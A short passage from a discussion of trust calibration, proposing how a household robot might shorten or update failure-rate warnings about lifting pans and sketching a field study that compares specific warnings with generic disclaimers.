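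A simple rule would be for the robot to warn when a failure is likely or dangerous, and otherwise do the job. It could shorten the warning once the owner knows it. After the third request it might say only "Still three in ten with full pans", and return to the full version when the failure rate changes or a guest asks. It would take a long study in real homes to find out whether people keep paying attention to a shortened warning for months.

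Specific warnings can also cause undertrust if they go out of date. If the robot keeps saying "three in ten" after an update has made it better with pans, the user will underestimate it. It could instead say what has changed and offer a demonstration with cold water.

Researchers could compare the three answers by assigning each to a different group of owners. They would collect the owners' estimates for the pan, the cup and the tea before anyone saw the robot lift a pan, then count how often the owners asked for each over several weeks. If the specific answer works as predicted, owners who hear it should ask for fewer pan lifts but just as many cups, whereas a disclaimer should reduce both.
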